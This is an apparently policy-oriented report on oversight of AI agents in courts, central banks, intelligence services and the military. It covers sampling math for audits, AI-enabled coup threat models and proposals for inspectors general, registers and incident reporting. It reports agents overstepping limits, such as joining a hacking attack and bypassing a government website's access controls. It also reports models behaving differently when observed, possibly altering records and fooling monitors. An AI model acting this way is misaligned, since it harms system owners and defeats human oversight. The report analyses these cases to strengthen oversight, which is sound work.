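Few public institutions could search hundreds of millions of transcripts, so a reviewer will usually check a sample. If a share *p* of outputs is faulty and the reviewer recognises a fault with probability *q*, then checking *n* outputs finds at least one fault with probability 1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*. The table applies this formula to a fault that occurs in 1 of 1,000 outputs.

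| Outputs checked | Reviewer recognises every fault | Reviewer recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 78% |

The first figure, for example, is 1 − 0.999^100. A reviewer who checks 100 outputs and finds nothing therefore learns very little about a fault this rare.

The formula assumes that the reviewer picks each output independently and at random. In practice, reviewers often save time by reading everything from one office or one week. Suppose 100 courts each use an agent to process 1,000 applications a year, and all 100 faults occur in one court, perhaps because only that court still uses an old form. The overall rate is still 1 in 1,000. A reviewer who draws 1,000 files at random from all the courts has about a 63% chance of finding a fault, while one who reads all 1,000 files from one randomly chosen court has a 1% chance.

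The misbehaviour in OpenAI's test was also concentrated in tasks that no model had ever solved. These were 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. A reviewer who looked only at successful runs would have seen very little of the misbehaviour.

Anthropic's incidents all came from tests built by one outside partner. They involved seven of roughly 481 million runs, so a random sample of 141,000 would have had about a 0.2% chance of including any of them. The first scan did much better because staff selected transcripts in which they thought Claude could have reached the internet. This approach is very efficient, but a mistake in the selection can leave out a whole incident, as it did with the one from January.

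A model may also behave differently under review. If it misbehaves in 1 of 1,000 real cases but only 1 of 100,000 cases that it recognises as tests, then 1,000 recognised tests have about a 1% chance of catching it. There is some evidence that models respond to an audience. When researchers asked Claude Mythos 5 about the harm it might have done, it admitted more if they told it that no outside observer would see the answers. Checking records of past work avoids part of this problem, because the model cannot predict which records someone will later read, but it does not help if the model has altered the records.

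A larger sample also does not help a reviewer with a blind spot. The formula treats recognition as a matter of chance, which implies that enough checking will eventually succeed. But a monitor that believes one model's claim to be in a simulation will probably believe the same claim from the next model.

### Could a court or an intelligence service do the same?

OpenAI and Anthropic could search old transcripts because they had kept them, including the agents' reasoning. Shielded institutions often have much less to search. The Dutch intelligence services' logs often didn't show whether an employee had been entitled to the data she retrieved, and logs like these would be even less likely to show why an AI agent had retrieved something. A customer may also find it hard to get a model's full reasoning from the supplier. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, let METR quote only 30 raw excerpts.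 The supplier might be able to interpret an institution's records, but may not be able to see them if they are on a classified network.

In the Hugging Face case, the victim was a technology company that could detect a break-in and announce it. If a court's agent rejected complete files, the applicants could also notice the error, because they would know they had sent every page, and enough complaints might expose the pattern. But people whose intercepted messages an agent misread would not know that anything had happened.

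Analysis is also expensive. In six days, METR used roughly $400,000 worth of AI computing, which OpenAI supplied for free. That amount is nearly a tenth of the annual budget of CTIVD, the Dutch intelligence watchdog. CTIVD would also have to run any such analysis on a secure network. A large central bank could probably afford the work and already has people who could do it.

The companies also had strong reasons to publish. On 4 August, 15 state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI that they intended "to take decisive action to protect our citizens". By September OpenAI was issuing reports under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). The letter may not have caused this. An intelligence agency, however, faces little comparable pressure, and secrecy law may forbid it to publish at all.

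Watchdogs with legal powers have one advantage over METR, which could investigate only because OpenAI invited it. METR admitted that it worried its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry had affected some judgement calls, though it stood by its conclusions. CTIVD can enter the Dutch intelligence services without an invitation, so it does not have to worry that its reports will affect its future access.

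Misalignment is not necessarily as common in courts and central banks as it was in these tests. The companies had deliberately switched off safeguards in the hacking tests, and Anthropic considers similar behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task. A judge's drafting assistant with those safeguards is a much smaller risk, but a military hacking unit might want them off for the same reason the testers did. Any office can also give an agent an impossible task by accident, for example when a manager tells it to close every file by Friday and half the files are missing documents.

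### Why the absence of known cases is weak evidence

None of the inquiries into shielded institutions described so far documented a case of misalignment, and there seems to be no well-known public case elsewhere. The Medicare breach comes closest because it involved a government agency, Services Australia, but that agency is not a shielded institution and the AI agent belonged to OpenAI.

A case becomes public only if the institution records what the system did, someone reviews the record, the reviewer recognises the problem, and someone publishes it. If each step had a 50% chance of happening once the previous one had, the public would learn of about 6% of cases.

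A reader might at first think it equally likely that one such case has occurred or that none has. If one had occurred, there would be a 94% chance that the public heard nothing, and if none had, the public would certainly hear nothing. Hearing nothing would therefore lower the reader's estimate that a case has occurred from 50% to 0.94 / (0.94 + 1), or about 48%. These numbers are invented, but the estimate changes very little unless most cases become public.

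For example, most of the 19 incidents had already happened by the end of June 2026, but OpenAI's disclosure page did not yet exist, so anyone looking there for evidence of misbehaving agents would have found none.

A lack of reported incidents is somewhat stronger evidence that none occurred where institutions barely use agents or, like New Zealand's two intelligence agencies, do not let AI make decisions. As institutions hand over more tasks to agents, there will be more opportunities for incidents, but institutions will not necessarily disclose more of them.

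### Fewer people who can refuse

Human staff also help detect abuses. A clerk who processes an unlawful order knows about it and may refuse, leak it or complain to an inspector. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove this check. Even dictators rely on soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government. If AI systems could do this work, a head of state, a general or the leader of an AI company could seize power with far fewer helpers.

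They identify three dangers. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could secretly train a system to behave normally in tests but serve one person. Or a small group could keep the most powerful AI to itself and use it to plan and carry out a coup.

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. The commander of the special forces later said he had received an order to drag legislators out and had not obeyed it. Legislators voted within hours to end martial law. An AI system trained to obey the president might have followed the order.

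An unlawful plan is also more likely to meet a refusal when it needs more people. Suppose it needs 100 officials, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. If 100 copies of a single AI model do the work and all respond alike, the chance is 5%. Real officials influence each other, so the first figure is too high, but a plotter would still find identical copies easier to manage. The Hugging Face attack is a small example of such uniformity, since more than 90% of the 533 agents already active in the message exchange quickly joined in.

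A coup carried out almost entirely by AI is a more distant danger than ordinary misuse. The AI that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. A coup also requires people or machines to hold buildings and streets, which software alone cannot do. But a plotter who needs 20 helpers instead of 2,000 already has a much better chance of keeping the plan secret, and surveillance is easier to automate than an army.

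Human refusal is also less reliable than a reader of the argument might expect. Many soldiers and officials have obeyed unlawful orders, and some coups have succeeded with their help. AI could even make abuse easier to prove if it left complete records that investigators could read.

Seizing power through AI would also be risky for the plotter. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotter would have to trust the AI, because few people would be left to control it. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. This risk might deter careful plotters, but some may not be careful enough to consider it.

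### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose designing AI agents to obey the law even when their users order them not to. They consider this especially important in government, where an agent loyal to its superior but indifferent to the law would be what they call an "AI henchman". Under their proposal, an agent asked to compile an unlawful list of the president's critics would refuse, as a conscientious official would. If a model reliably refused, every copy of it would refuse, so the uniformity of AI would be an advantage.

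The proposal works best for flagrant crimes. But in many disputes about state power, such as the one over purchased location records, lawyers disagree about what the law allows. An agent that refused whenever the law was unclear would be useless to an intelligence service, while one that always accepted the government lawyers' view would be a weak check. If the supplier decides how the agent interprets the law, a private company gains influence over the state. A government that controls the legislature could also change the law.

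Refusals could also be dangerous, since a military agent that mistook a lawful defensive order for a crime might leave soldiers exposed. A person can explain the situation to a hesitant officer, but an agent that gives way to a convincing explanation will also do so when the explanation is false.

The incidents of 2026 give reason to doubt that knowing a rule is enough to stop an AI agent from breaking it. METR found that agents joined the Hugging Face attack even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. In another case, Forlini reports that an OpenAI agent repeatedly questioned whether it was "ethical" to bypass the access controls on a government website, and then downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data.

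Anthropic's experiments are somewhat more encouraging. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised its attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. Before relying on an agent, a government could run a similar test by giving it plainly unlawful orders in a realistic exercise. It would also have to check whether the agent had recognised the exercise, because an agent could pass by refusing only when it suspects it is being tested.

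## Proposals for stronger checks that preserve independence

A government that tests an AI agent by giving it unlawful orders needs people who can run the test and are free to report a bad result. Few shielded institutions have such people outside their leaders' control. Five proposals would help: an inspector general for the US federal courts, an independent board for national security AI, registers of AI systems, technical evaluators with security clearances, and compulsory logs and incident reports with protection for whistleblowers. Each must address the worry that an outsider who examines an institution's AI will gain influence over its decisions.

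### Examining a system and examining a decision

Examining a system means finding out how accurate and secure it is and what records it keeps, which is different from asking whether a judge, central banker, analyst or commander reached the right decision.

| Institution | A question about the system | A question about the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Court | How often does the summary tool leave out an argument? | Was the judge right to reject the argument? |
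| Central bank | Does the model recognise announcements of price rises? | Should interest rates have gone up? |
| Intelligence service | How many planted messages reach the analysts? | Should the service have investigated this man? |
| Military | How often does the tool mistake a school for a base? | Should the commander have ordered this strike? |

An outsider can use invented or old material to answer all the questions about systems, without knowing what any official is working on. This matters most for courts, parliaments and central banks. Intelligence services and armed forces mainly need secrecy, so a reviewer with a clearance can reasonably examine their past decisions too.

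The US federal courts have resisted even an outside review of their computer systems. In August 2025 Senator Wyden, a Democrat, asked Chief Justice John Roberts to commission a public review of the courts' computer security by the National Academy of Sciences (Wyden, 2025). Hackers had broken into the courts' case management system in 2020 and again in 2025. Wyden did not suggest a review by the executive branch, partly because it "could raise separation of powers issues". The Administrative Office replied with its plans for modernising the system and sidestepped the request, according to Court Watch's *Chief Justice Stonewalls Congress on PACER Hack, Senator Says* (2025). The review seems unlikely to have threatened judges' independence, since it would not have examined how they decide cases.

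### When a research tool shapes the ruling

Legal research tools make the distinction harder to apply. Suppose a clerk asks one whether a dismissed worker can sue, and it finds 40 relevant precedents, half of which favour employers. The clerk reads only the first ten, and the tool has put eight employer-friendly cases among them. Every case is real and every summary is accurate, so a test for invented citations would find nothing wrong. But the judge who relies on the clerk's memo will think precedents favour employers by four to one.

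An outside tester could ask the research tool invented questions and discover that it lists employer-friendly cases first. Deciding whether this is a fault is harder, because those cases may be more recent or come from higher courts, and a good researcher would then list them first too. To call the ranking wrong, the tester would have to decide which precedents deserve the most weight, which is a judge's job. A tester who could also order the supplier to change the ranking might influence hundreds of rulings without speaking to a judge.

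However, the supplier already has this influence, because its engineers chose how the tool ranks cases. They probably did so without thinking about employment law, and judges may know nothing about their choices. Keeping testers out does not make judges any more independent of the supplier.

One solution is to have outsiders test the tool and judges decide what to do about the results. The tester would report the eight-to-two split to a panel of judges, who would decide whether the law justifies it and publish their reasons. The tester could also run checks that require no view of the law, such as rephrasing the same question the way a worker's lawyer would. If the tool then ranks the cases very differently, it is unreliable whichever side has the better precedents.

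Testers should also examine every tool on a fixed schedule, so that nobody can order an inspection the week before an important ruling. The testers would still have some influence, because they would choose what to measure. A bad result would also encourage losing parties to ask courts to reopen their cases, but judges would decide those requests.

Chat records are harder to check because they can also reveal how a ruling was drafted. When Judge Wingate's clerk in Mississippi used Perplexity to help draft an order, the prompts became both evidence about the tool and part of the ruling's drafting history. While a case is open, an examiner could see which tool the staff used and when, but not the text of the chats. After the case ends, a judge from another court could read the text and pass on to the examiner only what concerns the tool.

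### An inspector general for the federal courts

The idea of a judicial inspector general began with Republicans. In 2006, Senator Grassley and Representative James Sensenbrenner introduced bills to create one, and they used to introduce a version in every Congress, as Vladeck notes in *An Article III Inspector General*. Ten House Democrats introduced the current bill, the *Judicial Ethics Enforcement Act of 2025*, in March 2025. It went to the House Judiciary Committee and seems to have got no further.

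Under this bill, *H.R. 1811*, the chief justice would appoint the inspector general for four years after consulting congressional leaders from both parties. The inspector general could audit the courts, subpoena documents and testimony, take evidence under oath and hire outside specialists. The bill does not mention AI, but the inspector general could use these powers to audit how courts choose and check their AI tools. The inspector general could investigate a lower-court judge for misconduct only after the judiciary's own complaints process had finished.

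Glenn Fine, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, supports creating an inspector general for the federal judiciary. The judiciary has roughly 2,000 judges, 30,000 employees and an $8 billion budget, but none of the federal government's 74 inspector general offices covers it, according to the Harvard Gazette's *IGs oversee most federal agencies. Why not the Supreme Court?* (2024).

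For 20 years, judges and lawyers have opposed creating an inspector general for the federal courts. In 2006 a spokesman for the courts' Administrative Office called it "a serious incursion into judicial independence" (JURIST, *Federal courts say judiciary watchdog not needed*, 2006). The American Bar Association argued that only judges should discipline judges, without supervision by elected politicians (ABA Journal, *A Firm Stand*). Because the inspector general would report to Congress as well as to the chief justice, a congressional committee might press for investigations of judges whose rulings it disliked. This worry is reasonable, since both parties seem to support the proposal most when they are angry with the courts.

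The bill's limits address much of this. The inspector general could not punish a judge or review anything "directly related to the merits of a decision or procedural ruling". After critics raised concerns, a House committee amended the 2006 version to explicitly ban reviewing the merits. In *#CourtsToo*, a law journal article about harassment by judges, Johnson (2020) argues that a judicial inspector general would be constitutional even under a strict view of the separation of powers. According to the Office of Rep. Torres' *Fact Sheet on the Constitutional Basis for Congressional Oversight over Judicial Administration*, the Congressional Research Service has reached a similar conclusion about rules on workplace misconduct in the lower courts, provided that a judicial body mainly runs them.

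The bill's bigger weakness is that the chief justice could dismiss the inspector general at any time and would only have to tell Congress why. Unlike the 2006 version, the bill covers the Supreme Court, so the chief justice could dismiss someone who was investigating the chief justice's own court. The Federal Reserve has a better rule, under which two-thirds of the governors must agree to remove its inspector general. Congress could require a similar vote by the Judicial Conference. Congress could also state in the bill that testing a tool on invented cases does not count as reviewing the merits, which would prevent years of argument about research tools.

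### A board for national security AI

In 2024 the Brennan Center proposed that Congress either extend the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's powers to all AI in national security systems or create a new board on the same model. Just Security had published a similar call for a new body. Neither version had become law by late 2026.

The board would review an AI system from the decision to use it through its results, and could recommend that an agency stop using it. Its members would work full time and have expertise in machine learning and civil liberties. The law would explicitly give them access to training data, test results and the models themselves. Each agency would appoint a senior official to tell the board about every system it used or planned, so the board would not have to learn about them from the press. The board would have to ask agencies to declassify its reports.

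The proposed body would need far more money than the existing board it is modeled on. In 2023 that board had $12.3 million to oversee counterterrorism across the whole government, while the Justice Department's inspector general had $149 million for one department.

Events since 2024 suggest that presidents could remove any member of a new board who embarrassed them, even if the board had good access to secrets. President Trump left the existing board with one member, and the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* suggests that Congress could not protect a new board's members from dismissal.

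Congress could avoid this by making the board part of the legislative branch. Just Security's *Should Inspectors General Be Moved to the Legislative Branch?* proposes this for inspectors general, and it is already how the Government Accountability Office works, whose head the president cannot dismiss. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power, so such a board could not order an agency to switch off a system. That would not limit the Brennan Center's board, which would only make recommendations. The greater danger is that agencies would refuse to show their most secret systems to people who work for Congress, and Congress would have to use its control of their budgets to get access.

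### Registers of AI systems

Of the five proposals, registers have come closest to becoming law. The intelligence act that Congress passed in December 2025 requires each intelligence agency to track the effectiveness, safety, fairness and lawfulness of its AI systems, according to Lawfare. An agency can hardly do this without a list of its systems. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, describes the other duties as appointing chief AI officers and sharing reusable systems, and mentions no duty to give legislators a summary.

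The defence act passed at the same time requires the Pentagon to assess all its major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that a system counts as major only if at least 500 people use it each year. An office assistant with thousands of users would therefore qualify, but a targeting tool for 60 officers would not. A threshold based on the possible harm from a mistake would be better.

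Under the same act, when the Pentagon exempts an autonomous weapon from senior review, it must tell Congress's defence committees within 30 days and explain why. It does not have to tell them if the exemption lasts longer than planned, and Basumallik and colleagues suggest requiring this too.

In July 2026, Democrats in Congress proposed a freedom of information law for the courts. It would open some of the judiciary's administrative records, including technical audits of PACER, the online system for court documents (*Kamlager-Dove, Schiff, Johnson, and Goldman Introduce Judicial Reform Package*). The law would give the public some information about court technology but would not require a list of AI tools.

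Intelligence agencies could send a complete register of their systems to the intelligence committees, which already handle comparable secrets, and publish only the number of systems of each general type, since publishing the full list would show a foreign spy where to look. A useful entry would also include who last tested the system, when, and how often it was wrong. The Federal Reserve's public inventory leaves out these details.

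Agencies may also leave tools off the register, on purpose or because a department bought one without telling anyone. Auditors could check the register against spending records, which have already revealed AI purchases by offices in the House of Representatives.

### Evaluators who test the system in use

A register's value depends on the tests behind its entries. Just Security gives an example from 2017, when the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security criticised five trial programmes for monitoring social media because the department had not measured whether they worked. A reviewer who checked only that each programme had a policy and a manager might have approved all five.

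Evaluators with security clearances could test the version of an AI system that staff actually use, with its real settings and databases, because a model that does well in a supplier's demonstration may do worse on an agency's own files. To check a translation tool at an intelligence agency, for example, they would choose old messages at random, have linguists translate them without seeing the tool's version, and count the serious differences. If the tool gets 90% right, a test of 400 messages will measure this to within about three percentage points. At ten minutes a message, the linguists would need about 67 hours. Testing five dialects separately would take five times as long. The evaluators would keep the messages secret, so that nobody could adjust the tool to pass, and repeat the test after each major update.

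No American watchdog described so far has a team like this for secret systems, but parts of the idea have support. The Brennan Center wants the board it proposes to have staff who can audit AI and to be free to pay them competitive salaries. It notes that the Department of Homeland Security used this freedom when it planned to hire 50 AI specialists in 2024. Lawfare reports that the 2025 intelligence act directs the agencies to set risk-based testing standards, though standards do not provide an outsider to apply them.

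The Pentagon's main objection would probably be delay. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is a serious argument in a war, when a tool may save lives before its tests are complete. But a two-week test is a small delay for a tool that thousands of people may use for years, and in an emergency a few units could use the tool during testing.

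Each extra person with access could leak secrets, but the agencies already run that risk with their own staff. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow from inside the FBI for over two decades, and the office of Glenn Fine, the Justice Department's inspector general, later investigated why the bureau had taken so long to catch him.

### Logs, incident reports and whistleblowers

The most detailed plan for reporting AI failures is in a May 2026 draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Staff would have to report AI incidents promptly to one Pentagon official, who would look for patterns across the department. After the most serious incidents, the Pentagon would have to write a plan to fix the problem and confirm the fixes were in place before continuing to use the system.

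The definition of an incident includes unintended harm, near misses, and any case in which an AI system "operates outside approved safety, legal, or mission guardrails". It therefore covers misalignment as well as error. An agent that broke into another computer system during a test would count as an incident, even if it did no damage and nobody had told it to break in.

The draft was not yet law in early December. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* that by mid-October the full House had passed a defence bill and a Senate committee had approved its own, but Congress was still working on the final version.

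The draft requires a way to share relevant logs but does not require every system to keep them. Another section would partly fix this by requiring the Pentagon to write rules on "auditability" for AI that materially influences decisions about the use of force. Those rules could apply to software like Maven, which is mostly outside the existing directive on autonomous weapons, and could require logs of both its recommendations and officers' approvals.

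The official receiving the reports would work for the defence secretary and could withhold them, much as the Pentagon has held back its findings on the school in Minab. To counter this, the draft calls for a yearly report to Congress, mostly unclassified, with the number of incidents and the main trends. If the Pentagon reported only three incidents in a year of heavy AI use, the committees would have good reason to doubt the figure. They would still know little about any single incident unless they asked.

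The draft also protects people who report problems in good faith, including employees of contractors and subcontractors. In theory, an engineer at an AI company could therefore report a fault without putting the company's contract at risk. But the draft bans retaliation only when it is "on the basis of that report alone", so an official could give a second reason for ending the contract. It also gives the engineer no right to sue.

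*H.R. 1811* would give court employees that right if someone punished them for helping the inspector general, but this might not be enough. Johnson explains that law clerks often stay silent about harassment because they are starting their careers and need the judge's recommendation. A clerk who saw a judge paste a sealed document into a public chatbot would have the same reason to keep quiet, and would find it hard to sue over a lukewarm reference. A way to report anonymously to someone outside the judge's own court would help more. The Judicial Conference of the United States objected to an earlier bill with protections for court staff because it "interferes with the internal governance of the Third Branch", but the Conference could create an anonymous route without waiting for Congress.

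Intelligence officers can already complain legally through the Intelligence Community's inspector general. In 2019 one did so about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general considered the complaint urgent and credible, but the acting Director of National Intelligence at first withheld it from Congress. The intelligence committees learned of its existence from the inspector general. Trump dismissed him the following April.

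In July 2026 the House intelligence committee approved a bill that would give the inspector general law enforcement powers, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). Fox, the current inspector general, argues that such powers could have "protected whistleblowers" during past abuses. The powers might help him investigate retaliation but would not give his staff the direct access to agencies' records that he says they lack.
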